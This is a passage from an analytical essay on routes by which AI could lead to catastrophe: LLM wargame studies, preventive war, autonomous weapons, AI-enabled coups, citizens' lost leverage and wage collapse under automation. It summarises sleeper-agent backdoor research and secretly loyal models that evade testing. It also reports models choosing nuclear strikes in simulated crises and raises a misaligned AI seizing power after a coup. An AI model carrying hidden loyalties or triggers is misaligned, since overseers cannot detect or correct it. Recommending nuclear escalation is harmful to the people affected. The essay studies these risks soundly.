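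In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose drastic nuclear options short of all-out war, which were then escalated by a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

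GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. When the scenario set a final turn, it was far more aggressive and won 75% of its games. The deadline limited the number of turns left, not the time available for thinking, so this result doesn't show that time pressure makes AI dangerous. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

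The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that offered a concession would usually have lost ground and gained nothing in return, which makes the absence of concessions much less surprising. However, real leaders sometimes believe they are in the same position.

Jensen and colleagues avoided these incentives by asking for one decision at a time. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they chose to threaten nuclear use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some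 runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered a single question, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 9 of its 12 games against other models. Repetition may explain part of this difference. If an adviser had a 1% chance of recommending a nuclear strike at each of 50 independent decisions, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. The scoring rules and an aggressive opponent probably explain much of the rest.

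A different design can produce a peaceful result. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) tested a simplified Cuban Missile Crisis with at most four moves. Language models proposed actions, and a program then compared the outcomes and worked backwards to the best choices. Over 60 runs, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. In a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that models and human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models also became more or less aggressive depending on how the researchers asked for a decision.

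These experiments show that capable models can recommend nuclear threats or attacks, and that a model that looks safe in one test may not be safe in another. They can't show how often a real crisis would end in war, because no real officials were there to reject the advice and most of the studies had no human players for comparison. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) seems about right in treating such games as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a substitute for history or experiments with people. The results give any military that wants to use a model as an adviser good reason to test the complete system repeatedly over long simulated crises.

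### War to prevent a rival's lead

A state might also start a war deliberately because it expects to be much weaker later. The argument that AI could cause such a preventive war depends on five premises:

1. A rival will soon gain enough military power from AI to disarm other states or dictate to them.
2. The threatened state will recognise this before it happens.
3. It can't rely on the rival's promises, because a much stronger state could break them.
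4. An attack now would stop the rival or delay it for a long time.
5. War now would be less costly than the rival's dominance later.

The argument for a preventive attack is weakest on how much harm the war would do. An attack that reduced the chance of being dominated from 60% to 30% would make sense only if the war did less than 30% as much harm as domination. War with a nuclear-armed rival could easily be worse than domination. Early in the Cold War, American officials discussed attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, but the United States attacked neither. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

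A defender of the argument could reply that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence itself, perhaps by helping to find submarines or disrupt military communications. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might feel it had to act while it still could. Its leaders would first have to believe that the threat was real and close, which would be hard for them to know. Even METR's outside assessment of Anthropic was published with much of its most informative evidence redacted, and a foreign intelligence agency might see far less. This uncertainty could lead leaders to wait or to assume the worst.

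It is also unclear what an attack would achieve. AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and researchers in many places, whereas a reactor stands in one. Bombing a rival's data centres might destroy years of construction, but it wouldn't destroy knowledge of how to build the models. Turning a lead in AI into weapons also takes time, which gives other states a chance to catch up or strengthen their defences.

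In all of Payne's games about rising and declining powers, he found reasoning about acting before the balance of power shifted. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the rising power's scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again." Full-scale preventive war between nuclear powers looks unlikely. Sabotage or a cyberattack on a data centre would take fewer resources and seems more plausible, but the victim might respond with force, which could put the two countries in the kind of crisis where automated responses are most dangerous.

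### Replacing soldiers with machines

The slowest military route is already under way, but its progress is hard to measure because governments often publish drone figures without saying how many can select and attack targets on their own. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. People steered most such drones, and each usually flew a single attack, so these purchases resemble ammunition orders more than the growth of a robot army. Ukraine still needed large numbers of infantry to hold ground.

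The United States has bought fewer. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Press reports in 2025 put the number delivered in the hundreds. In late 2025, the Pentagon announced plans for a larger programme, starting with an order for 30,000 small attack drones in 2026 and rising to 150,000 in its final phase. Replicator's reported shortfall is a reason to wait for deliveries before drawing conclusions from these targets.

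Making drones is only part of replacing an army. Forces also need machines that can carry supplies, repair equipment and hold territory while an enemy jams their communications. Commanders have to learn to trust these machines, and governments have to approve their use. If robots eventually built most of the next generation of robots, production could become much faster, but testing and political decisions would still take time.

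The danger would grow as armies came to depend on the machines. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war, although it would still face retaliation. A flaw or security hole in widely used software could affect thousands of weapons at once. Leaders would also depend less on soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders, including orders to support a coup. But machines could also spare soldiers' lives and might make fewer mistakes than frightened people. None of these changes has to end in catastrophe, and a country could slow or reverse them as long as it kept enough trained people to fight without the machines.

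### How much warning each route would give

Automated escalation might leave only minutes between the first false alarm and a war that nobody could stop. But the danger would have begun years earlier, when governments bought the systems, connected them to weapons and decided when they could act without approval. That could leave a long time to notice the danger, though outsiders might see little of it because governments keep many of the rules for using these systems secret.

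Signs of a preventive war would probably appear over months or years, as leaders said they were running out of time to act and moved forces into position. But leaders often make threats and move troops without going to war. A cyberattack or a limited strike on a data centre could come with no visible preparation. Diplomats would have time to deal with the underlying fear, but perhaps not with the attack itself.

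Replacing soldiers with machines should give the longest warning, since factories, budgets and shrinking armies are difficult to hide. Autonomy is much easier to hide than hardware. If drones already carry the necessary sensors and computers, a software update could let them choose their own targets. A government could therefore spend a decade building a fleet that people steer, then remove human control in an afternoon, quite possibly during a crisis.

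## Political routes, from coups to the slow loss of citizens' leverage

An army of machines could also give someone control of the country it defends. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. With AI, a small group might seize power within days without their help. Governments might also gradually stop needing their citizens, over years or decades, and lose their reasons to listen to them.

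### Why a coup has needed so many people

On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted against the decree within three hours of its declaration. Yoon withdrew it before dawn. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out and that he hadn't done so.

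Political scientists call this kind of attempt a self-coup, because the leader already holds office and tries to take powers that the law doesn't allow, whereas an ordinary coup removes the leader. Both depend on armed people following orders. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and asked officers how they had chosen sides. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most said their political beliefs had little to do with it and they had backed whichever side looked more likely to win. A few refusals can therefore stop a coup, because other officers then expect it to fail.

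Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could replace the unreliable human accomplices that coups have needed. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a model to look neutral while secretly serving that person, and the loyalty might carry over to later models if AI systems help to build their successors. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, break into computers or design weapons. The plotters wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when no one else intervened.

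Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If machines do the work of seventeen, leaving only three people who must obey, the chance rises to 73%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but each person the plotters no longer need still makes the coup easier.

The argument assumes that AI can do these jobs reliably and that armed forces depend on it, neither of which is true yet. Automation could also protect against coups, because a system that refuses unlawful orders has no career or family to threaten. A plotter's opponents would have AI too. The danger is greatest when one group's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, or when a single developer supplies most of the systems the army uses.

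Plotters would also face a risk from their own AI. One reader commented in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to keep it in check. If the AI were misaligned, a coup could turn into an AI takeover.

### What outsiders could see beforehand

The last stage of a coup is already fast. Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende within a day in September 1973, and the Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 gave up after three days. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups since 1950, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. AI might shorten the last stage by a few hours, which would make little difference. It would affect the preparations more, and some of these are much easier to see than others.

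| Preparatory step | What outsiders could see | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain control of advanced AI | Company ownership and government contracts | Who can use the strongest unreleased models |
| Make it loyal to one person or group | Published rules on whom a system obeys | Secret training or instructions |
| Put it in charge of armed force | Purchases of drones, robots and surveillance equipment | Who can command them, and whether they refuse unlawful orders |
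| Weaken the people who could object | Dismissals of judges, generals and inspectors | Threats and blackmail |

Secret loyalty would probably be the hardest step to detect. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty that stays dormant until a coup begins might similarly get through ordinary testing. However, the researchers planted a simple trigger, and a model would need a far more sophisticated loyalty to help run a coup.

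The visible steps are ambiguous, because governments also buy drones and dismiss generals for ordinary reasons. Someone who looked at all four together might have years of warning if the army still had to buy its machines, but if the machines were already in service, the only preparation left might be to change the list of people who can command them.

### How governments could stop needing their citizens

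Citizens could also lose their leverage slowly, without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because the institutions need them, and they cite the development of modern states as evidence. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and those that needed motivated soldiers extended the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. They suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped produce democracy in South Korea and Taiwan about two generations later. If leverage took that long to build, it might also take a long time to disappear, though the two processes need not take equally long.

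Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how fast each kind of dependence would weaken. A rough order follows from what AI would have to replace.

The leverage citizens get from being able to stop complying could weaken early. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to, so a government that loses their goodwill would find it very hard to make them. Software that searches bank records, phone data and camera footage would make enforcement much cheaper, and many governments already hold the data. Where the law allows such searches, or nobody enforces the limits, citizens might lose this leverage in only a few years.

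AI could also take over much of the work of civil servants, who read documents, judge claims and draft rules. Ministers could keep signing every decision while AI writes the bills and advises on what the law means. Kulveit and colleagues note that, unlike officials, AI systems that stay under control don't build independent power bases or defy a minister on grounds of conscience. Laws and hiring rules would slow the change, but a government could keep officials on the payroll long after they had stopped making decisions.

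Soldiers and police would take longer to replace because the government would need capable robots. But it wouldn't need robots everywhere, because a small police force could prevent a protest if surveillance identified the organisers the week before. On the day, a large force might fail to stop it.

Taxes are probably the last thing states would stop needing from their citizens. In rich countries, roughly half of government revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, and much of the rest comes from taxes on what people buy. States could do without this money only after companies had automated a large part of the economy and governments had found ways to tax the profits.

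If this order is right, governments could have a long period when they can suppress opposition but still need taxpayers. They would have good reason to keep people healthy and productive, but less reason to let them choose who governs.

Pensioners are a problem for the theory that people's political influence depends on their usefulness to the state. They pay less tax than workers and can't fight, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote. A defender of the theory could reply that the officials who count pensioners' votes, and the soldiers who would have to help a government ignore those votes, come from a population that the state still needs. Nobody knows how long elections would bind governments that no longer needed their populations, though habit alone might keep them binding for decades.

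### What oil states can show

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states", most of them oil producers, as evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it doesn't depend on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia and Qatar fit the pattern. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969.

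Statistical studies disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over oil production from foreign companies. If so, the effect depends largely on whether the money goes straight to the government. A state that owned its country's AI systems, or relied on taxes from two or three AI companies, would be more like an oil state than one that taxed thousands of firms and their shareholders.

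Oil money hasn't made rulers fully independent of their people. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in extra spending, including on housing and jobs. The royal family didn't need its subjects' taxes, but it still had reason to fear their anger, and it relied on soldiers and police who might side with them. Oil states show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes but still depends on them in other ways. A government that didn't depend on its people at all could be much worse, but there is no historical case to check.

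The Gulf states also show that a country can depend on workers without giving them political power. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar but have almost no say in how the country is run, partly because the government can deport them and hire others. Workers get leverage from being hard to replace, and they could lose that leverage well before AI can do everything they do.

### Whether anyone would stay in charge

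Tom Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence in this way but doubts that everybody would. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems do what they want, they can ask for honest advice, learn that they are about to lose control and agree to prevent it. On this view, the slow route ends in power concentration. He guesses that all people losing power without misaligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

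States face the same competitive pressure as firms to hand decisions to AI. A president who insists on understanding each important decision could fall behind a rival who lets AI act immediately. As states hand over more decisions, leaders might keep their titles but choose only among options that AI systems have prepared, on matters they can no longer judge.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much supervision slows economic growth. Suppose close human supervision holds a country's growth to 5% a year while a less careful rival grows at 8%. After twenty years, the ratio of the rival's economy to the careful country's would have risen by about 75%. That is a serious disadvantage, but a country with nuclear weapons could survive it, and its leaders would have twenty years to negotiate. If the rival instead doubled its output every year, they might have only a year or two before having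 to choose between giving up control and being overwhelmed.

Davidson's objection seems strong if AI is reliable and the race is slow. A few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can often cooperate, and each has an interest in staying in charge. The objection is weaker if AI systems are slightly misaligned, because the leaders' AI advisers would have the same flaw that the leaders need to detect. Davidson also points out that people can hand decisions to AI without losing control, since a good adviser can help them get more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat the handover itself as the loss, which makes their conclusion easier to reach.

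The two outcomes could look much the same to ordinary citizens for a long time. Citizens would have little influence in either case, and income from capital would protect only those who owned enough of it and could rely on the state to respect their property. But a human ruler can be generous or change his mind. Whether his rule counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how badly he treats people and whether it can ever end.

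### How often political decline has reversed

Past declines in democracy provide a basis for comparison. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1, relying heavily on the judgement of country experts. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, used these scores to identify sustained declines. A decline begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1. They found 84 completed declines between 1900 and 2019 that began in democracies, and democracy broke down in 65 of them.

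Democratic decline can take years. Turkey's began in 2007, six years before the crackdown on the Gezi Park protests made it obvious, and Maerz and colleagues date the breakdown of its democracy to 2014. More than a third of the declines since 1946 that ended in breakdown also involved at least one coup, usually towards the end, so gradual erosion may make a sudden seizure of power easier.

Democratic breakdown has often been temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examined 204 completed declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, including some in countries that were already autocracies. In 98 of them (48%), the country began moving back towards democracy within five years of the decline ending. Forty-four of these reversals followed declines that began in democracies. Democracy had broken down in 39 of those 44 cases, and almost all of the 39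 countries became democracies again. Nord (2025) more recently counted 102 reversals out of 198 declines.

Among declines that reversed, the reversal came on average about five years after the decline had started. This figure is a poor guide to the typical decline because it leaves out those that never reversed. FMSH's *Disruption or Erosion?* puts the boundary between short and long declines at five years and finds that they unfold differently, with Hungary under Viktor Orbán as a standard example of the long kind. Some recent declines have been fast without AI playing much part. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem described the speed of decline in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency as "unprecedented in modern history" and no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy.

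Reversals have become more common, following 42% of the declines that Nord and colleagues place before the mid-1990s and 70% of those completed since. However, another 40 declines were still in progress at the end of 2022, and those that are hard to reverse may be over-represented among them. Outside forces also matter. Several European countries regained democracy in the 1940s because foreign armies drove out the Germans, and Nord and colleagues suggest that superpower support helped dictators survive during the Cold War.

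### When a political change becomes permanent

A political change becomes permanent once nobody who wants to reverse it will ever again have the means. As far as anyone can tell, no dictatorship has reached that point, because rulers have always depended on other people and have always died. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that leaders who came to power in a coup lasted about 5.4 years on average, while incumbents who carried out a self-coup stayed for about 10.8 years afterwards. The difference may come partly from the incumbents' existing control over the state.

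Nord and colleagues list the usual ways democratic decline is reversed: citizens mobilise, voters remove the government, members of the elite unite against the ruler, or the ruler makes a mistake. In Zambia, the opposition organised quietly for years and won the presidency in 2021, after about a decade of decline that had seemed to leave the ruling party secure.

AI enforcement could weaken each of these. A government that can read most private messages might have found Zambia's organisers long before the election. It could also keep holding elections while keeping serious opponents off the ballot. Elites have power because the ruler needs them to run ministries and command troops, and they would lose much of it if AI did that work. Better advice from AI might also help the ruler avoid some mistakes, such as calling an election he would lose.

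Even a ruler's death might not end the regime, because AI systems could keep enforcing his instructions or secure the succession for his chosen heir. It is uncertain whether they would, since the instructions would have to cover situations he didn't foresee, and rival heirs could fight over who has the right to interpret them.

Small changes in a regime's annual chance of falling make a large difference over long periods. A regime with a 10% chance of falling each year has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty years. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 95% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how much existing surveillance prolongs a dictatorship, let alone what much better AI would do.

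Such a regime could still fall if its software failed or a rival gained control of it, if the ruling group split, or if other states intervened. Control of one country also wouldn't determine humanity's future unless the regime came to dominate the others or most powerful states developed similar regimes, perhaps because they bought similar systems and feared similar rivals.

The timing depends on whether AI takes over enforcement before or after the seizure of power. A plotter who seizes a state still run by people has to keep their cooperation for years, and judging by history, his opponents have a fair chance of removing him. If the police, the army and the civil service already run on AI, whoever gains control of those systems may never need that cooperation. The coup would then be the point of no return, and nearly all the time for preventing it would have passed while an elected government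 was installing the systems for ordinary reasons.

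## Economic routes and the pace of automation

A government can stop relying on its citizens' taxes only after companies no longer need most of those citizens' work. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate that work, so this route requires neither a plot nor a war. Its speed depends partly on how soon AI can do most jobs and partly on how soon employers adopt it, and forecasters disagree more about adoption.

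### From lost wages to lost resources

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP). People spend their wages on what they want, so companies profit by supplying it. A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work to earn money, and she can pay for it because she does too.

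AI could break this circle in stages. Companies would give it tasks that it does more cheaply than people. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas an accountant needs years of training. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions for people, which software doesn't require. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in training in it, which makes the change harder to reverse.

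As companies need fewer workers, wages make up a smaller share of national income and the owners of machines receive more. Households that rely on wages then have less to spend. A growing share of production goes to other buyers, such as companies that want chips and power stations for their AI systems. In the extreme case, those buyers outbid people for land, energy and food.

Relative disempowerment becomes absolute when people's income no longer covers necessities, however fast the economy is growing. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income of 100 and spend 30 of it on necessities. The economy then grows tenfold, but their share of income falls to a fifth, so they receive 200. If competition for land and energy has made necessities seven times as expensive, they now cost 210. Measured against the average price of everything the economy produces, people are twice as rich as before,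 yet they can't afford necessities. Someone without savings would reach this point long before the average person. A government could delay it by reserving farmland or sharing out income.

### Why wages could rise until shortly before they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a mathematical model of how automation affects wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, and only people can do the rest. If machines can do a share F of all tasks, and labour is still scarce, output is

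Y = A × [F^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−F)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, A is general productivity, K is capital such as machines and computers, and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, which means that tasks depend on one another, just as a hospital with unlimited scans still needs someone to operate on patients.

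Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes them down by leaving the same number of workers with fewer tasks, which makes each worker's contribution less valuable. Labour stays scarce as long as F, the share of tasks that machines can do, is below K/(K+L), where K is capital and L is labour. Beyond that point, a person earns only as much as a machine that does the same amount of work.

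In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and σ is 0.2. Their equation then gives the following results, with wages and output both set to 1 before any automation:

| Tasks automated | Wage | Output | Labour's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 91% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
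| 85% | 6.0 | 9.5 | 63% |
| 88% | 3.4 | 10.7 | 32% |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then lose about 85% of their value while machines take over another 9% of tasks. If automation advanced by five percentage points a year, pay would rise for more than sixteen years and then collapse in less than two. During those sixteen years, anyone who warned of the collapse would seem wrong because wages would still be rising. Labour's share of income gives a slightly earlier signal, since it starts to fall while wages are still rising. But it also changes for other reasons, so economists might disagree about the cause until wages fell.

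This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, companies would build more machines, which makes workers scarcer by comparison and pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment, and they simulate it under four assumptions:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising.
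- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete.
- If that takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The 20-year and five-year figures come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023. The simulations therefore show what a given pace of automation would do to wages, but they are not evidence of how fast automation will happen. They also leave out unemployment, because Korinek and Suh assume that everyone who wants a job finds one at the going wage. Real workers would probably notice trouble sooner, as vacancies disappeared.

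Other assumptions change the outcome a great deal. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the first simulation. But people might insist on human priests and judges long after machines could do the work, and enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing. Average wages could also be misleading, because when Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, an ever-smaller group can earn ever-higher pay while automation devalues everyone else's work.

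Wages could collapse without causing starvation. In the example above, pay falls back to its level before any automation. But Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital can always do the same amount of work. If machines became cheaper every year, a worker competing with them could end up earning less than the price of food.

Serious competition for land would probably take longer. In the simulations, output grows by 18% a year once machines can do everything, which would make the economy a thousand times larger after 42 years. If energy use grew in proportion, it would then exceed a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But energy use normally grows more slowly than output, and shortages would slow output growth, so the economy could take much longer to reach that level or stop growing well before it. Andrew Critch is more pessimistic and has forecast that automated industry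 could drive humanity extinct.

### Slow diffusion or a fast transition

In Korinek and Suh's model, companies automate a task as soon as machines can do it profitably. In practice, diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, takes longer. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its transformative effects will take decades. They separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the necessary changes to organisations and laws. A research breakthrough speeds up only the invention.

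Products lag behind models because a capable model can still be unreliable. In slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Prospect describes two of the pair's other examples. Hospitals tried using AI to predict sepsis, but the systems often failed with real patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Narayanan argues that AI increasingly has to learn from real-world use, so cautious adoption also slows improvement.

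AI adoption can look faster than it is when measured by the number of users. Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this much use would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

Electrification is the standard historical comparison for AI. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. The economist Paul Krugman considers this a good comparison but thinks other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technology, and the boom from information technology petered out disappointingly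 early. A slow start followed by a large gain is therefore only one of several possible patterns for AI.

Radiology shows how AI can become good at a job's tasks without replacing the people who do it. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists clearly beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, a model like Korinek and Suh's could overstate how quickly better AI replaces people, even if its forecast of AI's abilities is right.

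Those who expect a fast transition doubt that past technologies are a good guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. To switch to electric power, a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas a company can get a better AI model overnight through software it already uses. AI that could read the staff handbook and learn a job from colleagues might also fit into an existing office much as a new employee does, with little reorganisation.

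A fast transition could also happen without old companies changing, because new ones built around AI could take their customers. If such firms started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 8% after three years, when most incumbents would still look healthy, and 64% after six.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether organisations must change to use AI or AI can fit into them as they are, and whether systems can become reliable in training or only through years of use. The answers probably differ between industries. A software company or call centre faces rivals that can undercut it within months, while hospitals, schools and government offices have licensing rules and little competition from start-ups. Physical work also can't be automated until robots can do it. I think a fast transition in office work followed by a slow one elsewhere is more likely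 than a uniform 5-year or 50-year process. It would resemble Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation, in which wages collapse and later recover.

### What firms and workers were doing in 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their use of AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed reports that the share was just over 21% in the second quarter, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, by contrast, firms had expected much faster growth than they achieved.

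Older figures aren't directly comparable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI use in producing goods or services, and now asks about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Adoption as measured by the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

On the current question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or six percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in about 11 more years. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest in the middle. A standard S-curve fitted to the same two figures reaches 90% in about nine years. Both estimates depend heavily on a small change. If the true rise was three points instead of four, the straight-line estimate would be 15 years.

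The adoption rate measures how many firms use AI, so even 90% adoption wouldn't mean that AI had replaced any workers. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a bank that automates its loan decisions. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which plots the Census figures up to August, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms use it, compared with over a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Workers also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

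Most of this use was shallow. In the working paper, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% of users relied on it only to help with tasks that people still did. If 30 of a company's 100 employees use AI for a fifth of their hours and it saves them 30% of that time, the company saves 1.8% of its working hours, which is little reason to dismiss anyone.

Only 2% of firms reported that AI had led them to reduce employment. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in many functions or invested heavily in running it. After controlling for those factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, but they suggest that adoption rates are the wrong way to track job losses. A company that already uses AI could replace half its staff after a software upgrade without changing the adoption rate.

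Young workers may be the first affected. In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In an update of August 2026, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement. AI may not explain the whole gap, because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The economists tried to allow for these factors by comparing workers within the same firm.

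Other research has found little effect on workers as a whole. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own, so the study is stronger evidence about slow early adoption than about the effects of current systems.

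The two findings are compatible. A company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and employment can fall in a small age group while total employment barely changes. Hiring fewer beginners could still matter later, because today's junior lawyers and programmers are the people who would check AI's work in fifteen years. If companies don't train them, going back to human labour will become slower and more expensive.

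### Whether owners would still steer the economy

Tom Davidson objects that people as a group needn't lose economic power when wages disappear. If AI systems earn no wages and own nothing, all the income they generate goes to the people who own them. Labour's share of income could fall to zero while the human share stayed at 100%, and human owners would still decide what the economy produces. Competition wouldn't change this, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, Davidson argues, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages.

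This is a serious problem for the claim that automation alone would disempower everyone, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to 90% of all shares, and the poorest half own about 1%.

If income shifted from wages to capital, the number of people who lost out would depend on economic growth. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and capital income 40%. If the economy grows tenfold and all income goes to capital, total capital income rises 25-fold. Someone who had received 4% of her income from capital would then break even, provided her investments kept pace with the average, while someone who had received 1% would lose three-quarters of her income. Without growth, a person would break even only if 40% of her income had come from capital. In either case, people with no capital would lose all their income,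 which could mean absolute disempowerment.

Owners might also keep their income but lose control over how it is used. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to leave more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI, and consumers to follow its recommendations. Someone whose pension is in an index fund already owns part of hundreds of companies without directing any of them. As with political leaders' AI advisers, the harm would come mainly from slight misalignment, which could let spending drift from what owners wanted while their account balances grew.

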